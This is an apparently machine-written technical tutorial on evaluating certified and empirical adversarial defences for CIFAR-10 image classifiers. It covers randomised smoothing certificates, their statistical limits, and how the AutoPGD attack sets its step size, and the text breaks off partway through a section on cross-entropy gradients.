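# Testing certified adversarial defences with adaptive attacks: AutoPGD, ACG and HopSkipJump on CIFAR-10

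## Certified and empirical defences, and the numbers that describe them

An image classifier takes an image's pixel values and returns one label from a fixed list. Neural networks that classify ordinary images well still fail on some images built to mislead them. An adversarial example is a misclassified image within a small, stated distance of one the network classifies correctly. A person usually can't tell the two apart. Researchers have proposed many defences since the early 2010s, but other researchers have broken most of them, often within months.

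Much of this work uses CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs in ten classes such as aeroplanes, cats and trucks. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the classifier receives 3,072 numbers, normally scaled from 0 to 1. The test set has 10,000 images, few enough to attack each one many times.

### Distances and threat models

Whether two images are close depends on the measure. The l1 norm of a perturbation adds up the absolute changes to all 3,072 numbers in the image. The l2 norm is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, and the l-infinity norm is the largest absolute change to any single number. Li, Xie and Li point out in *SoK* (2020), a survey of certified robustness, that in two dimensions the points within a fixed distance form a diamond under l1, a circle under l2 and a square under l-infinity.

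Epsilon is the size of the largest perturbation an attacker may make. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, sets it for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in the l-infinity norm and 0.5 in the l2 norm. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so the l-infinity limit lets an attacker change every value by up to eight steps. The l2 limit allows a change of only about 2.3 steps per value if the perturbation is spread evenly over the image, but it also allows a single value to change by half its range. A perturbation of eight steps in every value has an l2 length of about 1.74, which exceeds the l2 limit. Neither set of allowed images contains the other, so a result under one limit does not carry over to the other.

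The norm and epsilon are part of the threat model, which states what a defence should withstand. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) divide the threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. They expect attacks to stay within it too. If a defence claims robustness to l2 perturbations up to 1.5, an adversarial example found under another norm may be interesting, but it does not break the claim. They also follow an old rule of cryptography and assume that the attacker knows the whole defence, except that the defender may keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and impossible to extract. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input qualify, which matters for defences that add noise.

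Real attackers need not confine themselves to small l2 balls. Carlini and colleagues defend the restriction, arguing that a classifier that fails even there will almost certainly fail under realistic conditions too.

### Training against attacks, and proving that none exists

Adversarial training is the best-known empirical defence. For each training image, an algorithm searches within the budget for the perturbation that most increases the network's loss (its measure of error), and training then adjusts the network to lower the loss on the perturbed image. The search is usually projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly takes a step in the direction that raises the loss and moves the result back inside the allowed region if it has left it. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) established this method, but reported weaker results on CIFAR-10 than on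 MNIST, a simpler dataset of handwritten digits.

Adversarial training has held up well under later testing. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, retested its CIFAR-10 network with stronger attacks and found a robust accuracy of 44.04%, against the 47.04% first reported. Several other defences in the same test lost more than thirty percentage points of robust accuracy. Still, the evidence that an adversarially trained network is robust is that the attacks tried so far have mostly failed, and a new attack may lower its measured accuracy further.

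A certified defence comes with a proof that the classifier's answer cannot change within a given distance of an input. One way to get the proof is bound propagation, which passes intervals through the network instead of single numbers. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025) illustrates it with a toy network that computes 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂), where ReLU replaces any negative number with zero. If an attacker can set each input anywhere between −1 and 1, the sum lies between −2 and 2. The ReLU's result then lies between 0 and 2, and so does the network's output, so no attack can make the output negative. In a classifier, the same method gives an upper limit on how far each wrong class's score can rise above the right one's. If every limit is below zero, no attack within the given distance can change the label.

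Such bounds are always valid but often loose, because plain intervals do not record that two quantities depend on the same input. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) is always zero, but for x between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic bounds it only between −1 and 1. Exact methods exist, but the problem they solve is NP-complete, and in the worst case their running time grows very quickly with network size. Researchers therefore train networks for which faster, inexact bounds suffice, but this lowers accuracy on unaltered images. In the benchmark by Mao and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 network with standard training classifies 91.27% of unaltered test images correctly. PGD training at 8/255 lowers this to 78.71%. The best certified training method at the same perturbation size reaches 54.28%, and a verifier can certify 35.41% of the test images.

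Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of the input and returns the most frequent class, without changing the network's architecture. The network is called the base classifier, and the voting procedure built on it is called the smoothed classifier. The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier and holds with high probability, whereas a bound-propagation certificate holds with certainty.

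### Attacks, and what makes one adaptive

Attacks differ in the information they use. White-box attacks such as PGD compute gradients, which requires the network's weights. Two others are AutoPGD, which Croce and Hein introduced, and Auto Conjugate Gradient (ACG), which Yamamura, Sato and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method*. Score-based attacks need only the score the classifier gives each class; the usual example is Square Attack, a form of random search. Decision-based attacks such as HopSkipJump use only the predicted label. The last two kinds are black-box attacks, but an attacker who has the weights can, and sometimes should, use them too.

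An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence and targets its weak points. Any of the attacks just named can be adaptive or not, depending on how it is used. AutoPGD adjusts its step size as its search progresses, but it runs the same way whatever defence it faces, so the "Auto" in its name does not make it adaptive in this sense.

Carlini and colleagues warn that even the strongest published attack may work poorly or fail outright on a new defence, because its developers tuned it on the defences that existed at the time. k-Winners-Take-All, a CIFAR-10 defence, is an example. It replaces the network's usual activation function with a discontinuous one, which makes gradients nearly useless to an attacker. When Croce and Hein tested it, the gradient-based attack FAB found no adversarial examples, so robust accuracy stayed at the clean figure of 79.28%. Square Attack, which needs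 no gradients, reduced it to 20.44%. An evaluation that used only FAB would therefore have greatly overstated the defence's robustness.

An attack can also be called adaptive without being adapted to the defence it tests. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen published defences, nearly all of which had evaluations described as adaptive. A common fault was to reuse an attack that had defeated an earlier defence without asking what the new defence had changed. Expectation over transformation, which averages gradients over a defence's random choices, can be misused in the same way. Its inventors developed it for randomised transformations of the input, and it may not be enough against a randomised defence of another design.

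For many conventional networks, the standard tests seem close to the best anyone can do. AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's ensemble of two AutoPGD versions, FAB and Square Attack, leaves the top CIFAR-10 model in the RobustBench paper with 66.58% robust accuracy, and the lowest figure from any attack on that model is 66.56%. But Croce and colleagues get this reliability partly by excluding classifiers with zero gradients, classifiers that run an optimisation loop for each input, and randomised classifiers. Randomised smoothing, as people run it in practice, is in the last group, so AutoAttack's good record on the leaderboard is weak evidence of how well it tests smoothed classifiers.

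### How the accuracies relate

Take one test image and a radius epsilon. Suppose a valid proof shows that the classifier's answer cannot change within epsilon, and the answer is correct. Then the classifier returns the correct label everywhere within epsilon. And if that is so, no attack that respects the budget can find an adversarial example. Each statement implies the next, so counting the images for which each one holds gives

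certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ robust accuracy under any attack.

True robust accuracy is the number people most want, but they can rarely compute it exactly. Croce and colleagues note that for l_p budgets the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Researchers therefore bound it from below with verification and from above with attacks.

The inequality requires the same classifier, inputs, norm and radius on both sides. These conditions are easy to break by accident. An attack on the base classifier does not test a certificate for the smoothed one, and an evaluation on the first thousand test images does not bound a figure for all ten thousand. For smoothed classifiers, the inequality also needs a small statistical allowance, because each certificate comes from random samples and has a small chance of being wrong. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized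 Smoothing* (2019) therefore calls the quantity it plots "approximate certified accuracy".

A successful attack proves that the classifier gets a particular image within the budget wrong. If the classifier is randomised, its answer can vary, so one has to run the image several times. When an attack fails, an image that fools the classifier may still exist within the budget. Adding more attacks can only lower the measured robust accuracy or leave it unchanged.

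Verification, by contrast, can underestimate robustness. When a verifier does not certify an image, the image may be vulnerable, or the bounds may have been too loose or the computation too slow. Mao and colleagues trained a network with PGD at 2/255 on which 72.41% of test images survived their attacks, but their verifier certified none of the first ten images it tried, at up to 1,000 seconds each. Only a complete verifier, which fails to certify an image only when an adversarial example exists, removes this uncertainty, but complete verifiers do not scale.

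Researchers sometimes use the inequality to check a certificate. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reports that accuracy under AutoAttack exceeds certified accuracy at every budget tested, and presents this as a sign that the certification is correct. The check is reasonable but lenient, and its value depends on the strength of the attack. If the attack did nothing, robust accuracy would equal clean accuracy and the certificate would still pass.

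Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) stress in *Position* that even a flawless certificate guarantees only a constant answer, which may be wrong. A classifier that labels every image "cat" would have a certificate of unlimited radius across all of CIFAR-10. Certified accuracy counts only correct answers, so that classifier would score 10%. In use, however, the true label is unknown, and the input may already be an adversarial example with its own certificate. An l_p certificate also does not normally cover rotations or other changes outside its threat model.

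*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) partly answers this objection by showing that, under a mild assumption about how the data and their true labels are distributed, certified accuracy is a lower bound on expected accuracy under a norm-bounded attack. Cullen and colleagues are still right that a certificate cannot show that a single input of unknown origin can be trusted. The two positions are compatible because the theorem concerns the average over many inputs.

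### Two definitions of attack success rate

Papers on attacks tend to report an attack success rate (ASR), while papers on defences report robust accuracy. Converting one into the other requires knowing how the ASR counts images that the classifier got wrong before any attack. Carlini and colleagues mention in a footnote that this practice varies.

Yamamura and colleagues report a clean accuracy of 87.11% for a CIFAR-10 network that Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika published in 2019, and an attack success rate (ASR) of 43.82% against it for AutoPGD with five restarts at 8/255. If the ASR is a share of all test images, the network's robust accuracy is 100 − 43.82 = 56.18%. In that case, the attack broke 87.11 − 56.18 = 30.93% of the test set, and the network misclassified the other 12.89% counted in the ASR without any attack. The attack therefore succeeded on 30.93 / 87.11 = 35.5% of the images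 that the network first classified correctly.

The 43.82% is a share of all images. A table in the ACG paper describes success as a percentage "among all attacked images", and Croce and Hein's separate results support this. Yamamura and colleagues report an ASR of 43.03% for AutoPGD with a different loss function and five restarts on this network. Croce and Hein ran AutoPGD with that loss and the same number of restarts, and report a robust accuracy of 56.96% over the whole test set. The two figures add up to 99.99%, which they would not do if the ASR left out images the network misclassified before the attack.

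The definition matters more when the classifier is less accurate. On CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with a hundred classes, the corresponding network by Hendrycks and colleagues has a clean accuracy of 59.23% and an ASR of 69.50%. The network had already misclassified more than half of the images counted as successes before any attack. Among images it first classified correctly, the ASR is 48.5%.

Other papers use the narrower definition. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), which studies network traffic rather than images, computes ASR over correctly classified inputs and reports 1 − ASR alongside certified accuracy. It warns that the denominators differ, since certified accuracy counts every input, and that its attack budget is in the l-infinity norm while its certificates are in l2.

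The warning matters because the narrower definition raises the attack side of the comparison. For the CIFAR-10 network above, one minus the narrower rate is 64.5%, about eight points higher than its robust accuracy. A claimed certified accuracy of 60% at 8/255 would look consistent with 64.5%, even though the attack had already refuted it. Multiplying 64.5% by the clean accuracy of 87.11% gives the robust accuracy of 56.18%, which belongs in the inequality.

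## How randomised smoothing produces a certificate

Unlike bound propagation, randomised smoothing needs only the network's predictions on noisy images, so it applies to a network of any size or design. Researchers first used such noise as a defence without proving that it worked. The first proven guarantees were valid but smaller than they could have been. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter then proved the best possible guarantee for Gaussian noise.

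Write f for the base classifier, x for the image and σ for the noise level. The noise ε adds an independent Gaussian random number, with mean zero and standard deviation σ, to each of the image's 3,072 values. The smoothed classifier g then returns the class that f is most likely to give:

g(x) = the class c that maximises P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

At σ = 0.25, the noise typically moves each colour value by about 64 of the 255 steps. The whole noise vector has an l2 length of about 13.9, while the perturbations it protects against are shorter than 1. A network trained only on clean photographs usually classifies such noisy images badly, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy copies. The certificate is valid however the network was trained, but if noise often changes the network's prediction, the vote is split and the certified radius is small or there is none.

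### Where the radius comes from

Let pA be the probability that f returns the most common class, A, on a noisy copy of x, and let pB be the probability of the runner-up. If an attacker adds a perturbation δ to the image, the noisy copies follow a Gaussian distribution with the same spread, centred at x + δ instead of x. When δ is short compared with σ, the two distributions overlap heavily. Most of the noisy images that were likely before are still likely, and f gives the same answers on them, so the class probabilities can change only gradually as δ grows.

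The proof makes this exact by constructing the base classifier f that would lose the most votes for A. The move makes images further along δ more likely and images on the opposite side less likely. The ratio between an image's likelihoods before and after the move depends only on its position along δ. In the worst case, f therefore returns A on the side that becomes less likely and another class on the other side, with a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma from hypothesis testing, no other classifier with the same pA loses more votes.

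With a flat boundary only one dimension matters. Write Φ(z) for the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ for its inverse. Before the move, the boundary lies Φ⁻¹(pA) standard deviations ahead of the centre of the cloud. The move brings the centre closer to it by ‖δ‖/σ standard deviations, where ‖δ‖ is the l2 length of δ. Therefore

probability of A at x + δ ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ),

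and by the same argument

probability of any other class at x + δ ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖/σ).

Class A stays in front as long as the first bound exceeds the second, which happens when ‖δ‖ is smaller than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

The formula depends on δ only through its length, because this kind of Gaussian noise has the same distribution in every direction. The certificate therefore uses the l2 norm.

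Take σ = 0.25, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.05. The formula gives a radius of 0.37. If pB is unknown, it can be no larger than 1 − pA, or 0.1, and since Φ⁻¹(1 − p) = −Φ⁻¹(p), the formula shortens to

R = σΦ⁻¹(pA),

which gives 0.32. This is the exact formula for two classes and a safe one for more. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, note that many papers state the longer formula but use the shorter one in their code. Usually this costs little, because most of the votes that A does not get go to a single runner-up. But the short formula certifies nothing when pA is below one half. With pA = 0.45 and pB = 0.1, the long formula would still give a radius of 0.14.

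*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) derives the same radius with a shorter proof. It shows that, when σ is 1, Φ⁻¹ of a smoothed class probability can change by at most one unit per unit of distance. For other noise levels the limit is 1/σ. Since the top class's value can fall at this rate while the runner-up's rises at the same rate, closing a gap of Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB) takes a distance of at least σ/2 times that gap. The paper also shows that a similar bound on the raw probabilities is weaker, never certifying more than about 0.63σ even when the vote is unanimous.

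The formula is tight because R is the largest radius that pA and pB alone can guarantee. For every perturbation δ longer than R, some base classifier has these vote probabilities at x but a different smoothed answer at x + δ. A particular smoothed network may be robust well beyond R. Cohen and colleagues construct a classifier whose smoothed answer is the same everywhere but whose certified radius at one point can be made arbitrarily small. For a linear two-class classifier, by contrast, the certified radius equals the distance to the decision boundary.

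### From votes to a certificate

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so in practice one estimates it by sampling. The procedure that Cohen and colleagues call CERTIFY has four steps:

1. Classify a small number of noisy copies, normally 100, and take the most frequent class as the candidate for A.
2. Classify a much larger number of fresh noisy copies, normally 100,000, and count the votes for the candidate.
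3. Compute a lower confidence bound on pA from that count, with error probability α, normally 0.001.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the candidate and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

The second sample has to be separate because reusing the first would overstate the support for a class that led it partly by luck. If the wrong class wins the first hundred votes, the procedure usually abstains, because that class gets less than half the votes in the larger sample.

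Step 3 uses the Clopper–Pearson bound, the value of pA at which a count at least as high as the observed one would occur with probability exactly α. If 99,000 of 100,000 votes go to the candidate, the bound is 0.989 and the radius at σ = 0.25 is about 0.57. The radius would be 0.58 if the true probability were known to be 99%. With 990 of 1,000 votes, the observed share is the same, but the bound drops to 0.976 and the radius to 0.49.

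The 0.001 failure probability applies to each image separately, which allows an average of up to ten false certificates over the 10,000 images of the CIFAR-10 test set. Cohen and colleagues give a formula for a lower bound on the true certified accuracy, based on the measured figure. For a measured 61% on the full test set, the bound is 60.8% with 99.9% confidence, so the inequality between certified and robust accuracy needs only a small statistical allowance.

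### The sample size caps the radius

Even a unanimous vote leaves some doubt about pA. If its true value were p, all n samples would agree with probability pⁿ. Setting this equal to α gives a lower bound of α^(1/n), and the largest radius that n samples can certify is

R = σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

For σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001, the cap rises slowly with the number of samples:

| Samples, all in agreement | Lower bound on pA | Certified radius |
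|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.93325 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.99312 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 0.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999993 | 1.09 |

Increasing the number of samples from 1,000 to 100,000 raises the maximum radius by only about half. A radius of 1.0, or 4σ, requires about 218,000 unanimous votes (the original paper rounds this to 10⁵). The cap would apply even to a classifier that gave every image the same label and so had no adversarial examples.

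The cap is visible in the CIFAR-10 results of Cohen and colleagues, who used 100,000 samples per image. The table gives certified accuracy at several l2 radii. At radius zero, this is the smoothed classifier's accuracy on unaltered images.

| σ | Cap | r = 0 | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.46 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
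| 0.50 | 1.91 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 32% | 22% | 8% |
| 1.00 | 3.81 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 28% | 22% | 14% |

At σ = 0.25, a quarter of the test images have certificates at radius 0.75 and none have one at 1.0. The lack of certificates at 1.0 is not evidence that adversarial examples exist at that distance. More noise raises the largest radius that can be certified but makes the images harder to classify, so no single σ is best at every radius. A better base classifier also helps. Salman and colleagues raised the best certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 43% to 58% by training the network against attacks on its smoothed version, without changing the certification procedure.

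Readers can also use the cap to check published figures. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, 2026) includes a CIFAR-10 comparison in which the certified accuracy of ordinary smoothing at σ = 0.25 again falls to zero at radius 1.0. Three variants of smoothing with the same σ keep between 5.7% and 16.2% at radius 1.5. The ordinary formula would need about seven billion unanimous votes to reach that radius. The variants' figures can be sound only if their methods use a different certificate, and a reader should look for it before relying on the figures.

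Certification is slow. Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image on one graphics card. At that rate, the full test set would take about 42 hours. *RRISE* (2026) gives a figure of over 1,500 GPU-hours for certifying 50,000 images from ImageNet, a collection of much larger photographs. It proposes a second network that predicts the vote, with a calibration step to keep the certificates statistically valid.

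Another way to save time is to stop sampling once the answer is clear. Checking only whether an image has a radius of at least 0.5 at σ = 0.25 takes about 300 votes if they are unanimous. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) develops confidence bounds that stay valid when sampling stops early. At radius 0.5 on CIFAR-10, its best method needed 531 samples on average, compared with 1,976 for an earlier adaptive method.

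### Converting between l2 and l-infinity

Many CIFAR-10 attacks use the l-infinity norm, so comparing them with an l2 smoothing certificate requires a conversion. If no value in an image changes by more than t, the l2 length of the perturbation is at most t√d, where d is the number of values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and √3,072 is about 55.4, so an l2 certificate of radius R implies an l-infinity certificate of radius R/55.4.

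An l2 radius of 0.25 certifies an l-infinity radius of only 1.15/255, and even the maximum radius of 0.95 at σ = 0.25 certifies only about 4.4/255. An attack that uses the full l-infinity budget of 8/255 can move an image by 1.74 in l2, so it can succeed without contradicting an l2 certificate of 0.5.

The conversion works well enough for small budgets. Salman and colleagues certified 68.2% of CIFAR-10 test images at 2/255, which corresponds to an l2 radius of 0.435, while the best certified defence designed for l-infinity in their comparison reached 63.6%. The conversion works less well at 8/255. Their best smoothed classifier has a certified accuracy of 25% at an l2 radius of 1.75, which is just enough to cover that budget. Mao and colleagues certified 35.41% at 8/255 without smoothing.

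### Why another kind of noise does not solve the problem

Gaussian noise suits the l2 norm, and Cohen and colleagues suspected that other distributions would give similar guarantees for other norms. They were right about l1, but three papers from early 2020 found strong limits for l-infinity.

Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, consider noise that is independent and identically distributed across the image's d values, and a base classifier that uses only the sum of those values. If an attacker raises every value by t, the sum rises by td. The noise in the sum has a standard deviation of σ√d, because independent noise partly cancels. Raising every value by a few times σ/√d therefore moves the sum by a few standard deviations, which is enough to outweigh the noise. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, raising every value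 by 8/255 moves the sum by nearly seven standard deviations.

A certificate that relies only on pA and pB has to hold for this classifier too, which gives an upper limit on the l-infinity radius:

R ≤ (σ / (2√2 · √d)) × (1/√(1 − pA) + 1/√pB).

With σ = 0.25, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, no noise of this kind can certify an l-infinity radius above about 2.6/255 on CIFAR-10, and Gaussian noise already certifies 1.5/255. This limit is loose when pA is close to 1. For that case, Kumar and colleagues prove a tighter limit for a family of noise that includes Gaussian and Laplace, and it exceeds the Gaussian certificate only by a constant factor. Noise spread evenly over a cube does worse than Gaussian noise, although it seems the natural match for l-infinity, and its certified radius shrinks in proportion to 1/d.

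Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) prove in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* that any noise that certifies a fixed l-infinity radius for all base classifiers must have variance that grows in proportion to d in at least 99% of the image's values. Because pixel values have a fixed range, this noise obscures the content of a large enough image. They conclude that smoothing can do little better than certifying in l2 and dividing by √d.

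Yang and colleagues regard that result as indirect evidence, because needing large noise does not itself bound certified accuracy. Their own theorem, the most general of the three, covers every smoothing scheme that uses only the label probabilities, including schemes that choose different noise for each input. It rules out useful certified accuracy at l-infinity radii beyond the order of 1/√d when d is large. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) still describes its l-infinity radii on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet as "inherently small" for this reason.

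These theorems limit what one can prove from the votes. A smoothed classifier may well withstand larger l-infinity perturbations than its certificate covers, and a method that uses more information about the base classifier may be able to prove this. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) mentions double sampling as one candidate, though it requires more computation. The growth with d is less of a problem for ordinary photographs, since Cohen and colleagues show that a higher-resolution image stays recognisable under more noise. This does not help with CIFAR-10, whose images have a fixed, low resolution.

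### The ideal classifier and the one that runs

The smoothed classifier g is deterministic. Once f and σ are chosen, each image has fixed vote probabilities and therefore a single answer, apart from exact ties. But nobody can run g, because those probabilities are unknown. Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022), in *Randomized Smoothing Under Attack*, stress that the certificate applies to this ideal classifier, while users get a sampled version that takes a vote over n noisy copies and may give a different answer if run again on the same image.

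Cohen and colleagues' sampled version, PREDICT, compares the two most frequent classes and abstains unless a statistical test at level α rules out an even split between them. With 100 noisy copies, votes for only two classes and α = 0.001, it answers if the vote is 67–33 but abstains if it is 66–34. It returns a class other than g's with probability at most α. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000.

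The two versions differ most near a decision boundary. Suppose an attacker finds a point inside the certified radius where pA has fallen to 0.51. The ideal classifier still returns A, so the certificate holds. With two classes, a plain majority vote over 100 copies picks the wrong class in about 38% of runs. PREDICT with 100 copies abstains almost every time. With 100,000 copies, the majority vote and PREDICT both return A almost every time. For a base classifier with a flat boundary and σ = 0.25, such a point lies only 0.006 from the smoothed boundary, but with few samples, predictions are unreliable much further from the boundary.

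An attacker can therefore make the sampled classifier abstain without leaving the certified region. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a defender worried about this could certify a smaller radius within which A keeps a clear lead. The bound on A's probability implies that subtracting σΦ⁻¹(0.8) from the radius σΦ⁻¹(pA) guarantees A at least 80% of the votes, which is nearly always enough to keep PREDICT from abstaining with 100 copies. At σ = 0.25 the reduction is 0.21, so a radius of 0.95 becomes 0.74.

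Randomness also makes it less clear what counts as an adversarial example. Maho and colleagues propose setting a level, such as 80%, and counting a point as adversarial only if the sampled classifier gives a different answer from g's original one at least that often. Under a majority vote, such points lie outside the ideal classifier's true radius for any level above one half. A single wrong answer inside the radius can be due to chance in the sampling, so refuting the certificate requires a point there where a large sample shows that another class has more votes than A.

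## AutoPGD: gradient ascent that sets its own step size

To refute a certificate or lower a defence's measured robust accuracy, an attacker has to find an allowed image that the classifier gets wrong. There are too many allowed images to try them all. Even if each of the 3,072 colour values could only stay the same or move eight steps up or down, there would be 3 to the power of 3,072 candidates. An attacker who has the network's weights can instead compute gradients, which show how a small change to each value would affect the loss. PGD follows these gradients with a step size chosen in advance, while AutoPGD (APGD) adjusts the step size automatically as it runs.

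### Projected gradient descent

Write L(x) for the loss of the network on image x, given the correct label. Let S be the set of allowed images, which lie within epsilon of the original and have all their values between 0 and 1. PGD starts at the original image or at a random point in S and repeats

xₖ₊₁ = P(xₖ + η dₖ).

Here dₖ is the uphill direction at xₖ, η is the step size, and P moves a point outside S back into it. The method is called "descent" because it comes from minimisation, but an attacker uses it for maximisation. Under the l-infinity norm, dₖ is the sign of the gradient, so every colour value with a nonzero gradient changes by η, and P then clips any value outside its allowed range. Under l2, dₖ is the gradient scaled to length one.

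PGD keeps its step size η fixed, and Croce and Hein trace several of its failures to this. A fixed step does not guarantee convergence even on convex problems, where every local optimum is global. If epsilon is 8/255 and PGD starts from the original image with a step of 2/255, each colour value can only take nine positions, from −8/255 to +8/255 around the original in steps of 2/255, unless it reaches its minimum or maximum on the way. A longer step crosses the allowed region in fewer iterations but can jump back and forth over the best point.

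PGD also uses the same step size however many iterations remain and whether or not the loss is rising. In Croce and Hein's tests, the loss levelled off after a few iterations except with extremely small steps, which did not give better final results. The number of iterations is therefore a poor guide to how strong a PGD attack is.

### How AutoPGD chooses its steps

AutoPGD begins with long steps that explore the allowed region and shortens them when progress slows. Each iteration first makes an ordinary PGD step to a provisional point z, then mixes in part of the previous move:

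zₖ₊₁ = P(xₖ + ηₖ dₖ)

xₖ₊₁ = P(xₖ + α(zₖ₊₁ − xₖ) + (1 − α)(xₖ − xₖ₋₁)), with α = 0.75.

The last term is momentum, which keeps the search from reversing completely when the gradient changes sign. The initial step is 2ε, the full width of the allowed range, so under l-infinity the first step moves each value to one edge of its range.

At epsilon 8/255, a colour value can move at most 8 units of 1/255 from its original. If its gradient is positive, the first step would raise it by 16 units, and the projection cuts that to 8. If the gradient then turns negative, plain PGD with the same step size would move the value to −8 relative to the original, while AutoPGD moves it to 8 + 0.75 × (−16) + 0.25 × 8 = −2.

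AutoPGD reviews its step size only at checkpoints, which it places at fixed fractions p of the available iterations:

p₀ = 0, p₁ = 0.22, pⱼ₊₁ = pⱼ + max(pⱼ − pⱼ₋₁ − 0.03, 0.06).

The first interval covers 22% of the run. Each later one is three percentage points shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of 6%. For 100 iterations the intervals are 22, 19, 16, 13, 10, 7, 6 and 6, which puts the checkpoints at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. With 1,000 iterations the first checkpoint comes at iteration 220, so a longer run explores for more iterations at the initial step size.

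At a checkpoint, AutoPGD halves the step if either of these conditions holds:

1. Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
2. AutoPGD left the step size unchanged at the last checkpoint and has not found a higher loss since then.

In a 100-iteration run, at least 17 of the first 22 steps must raise the loss for the step size to stay at 2ε. The second condition detects cycles. If the loss repeatedly rises for three steps and then drops back to where it began, three quarters of the steps are successful, but the search makes no progress.

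After halving the step, AutoPGD returns to the image with the highest loss so far and continues from there, because shorter steps search only nearby. Halving at each of the first seven checkpoints would reduce the step from 16/255 to 0.125/255. The eighth checkpoint has no effect in the published algorithm because no step follows it. The constants are the same for every network, and the user sets only the number of iterations. Auto Conjugate Gradient uses the same step-size rule with a different search direction.

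### How much the step rule helps

Croce and Hein ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 iterations at seven step sizes, from 2ε down to ε/100, on two adversarially trained networks each for MNIST and CIFAR-10. AutoPGD reached a higher loss at every iteration budget they tried, from 25 to 1,000. With a larger budget, its loss rose more slowly at first but ended higher.

The effect on robust accuracy is smaller. On 43 networks trained for l-infinity robustness, Croce and Hein compared AutoPGD with six versions of PGD, with and without momentum and at three step sizes each. Every attack had 100 iterations and five restarts. With the cross-entropy loss, AutoPGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks. Average robust accuracy was 54.00% under AutoPGD and 54.84% under the PGD version that most often came out best. The comparison gives PGD an advantage, though, because the best fixed step size varied by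 network and an evaluator would have had to try several.

Where PGD won clearly, its best step size was usually 2ε, which did badly on most other networks. Croce and Hein describe PGD with such a long step as an informed random search. They suspect that these defences distort the loss so much that following its gradient closely no longer helps.

An independent comparison supports adaptive steps. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks, with up to 2,000 forward and backward passes through the network per image. It scored each attack by how closely its results, over a range of perturbation sizes, matched the best results of all the attacks combined. On five CIFAR-10 networks under l-infinity, targeted AutoPGD scored 97.6% and untargeted AutoPGD 97.5%, ahead of every other attack. No attack that came first under any norm used a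 fixed step. No attack scored 100%, so even the best one missed smaller perturbations that others found.

AutoPGD's performance also depends on the implementation. The original code was among the best performers on CIFAR-10, but the version in the ART library was among the worst, scoring 77.5% under l-infinity and about 26% under l1. Cinà and colleagues attribute much of the difference to ART's default of five random starts instead of one. In their setup, AutoPGD has to run at several perturbation sizes to find the smallest that works, and the extra starts used up its allowance before it could try smaller sizes.

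### Why cross-entropy can fail

Even a well-chosen step is useless if the gradient is zero. Write zᵢ for the network's raw score, or logit, for class i, and y for the correct class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities,

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ),

and the cross-entropy loss is −log p_y. Its gradient with respect to the image is

∇CE = −(1 − p_y)∇z_y + Σ pᵢ∇zᵢ, where the sum runs over the wrong classes.

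Following this gradient lowers the correct class's logit and raises the others. But when the network gives the correct class a probability p_y close to 1, the other probabilities are close to 0, so every term in the formula is almost zero.

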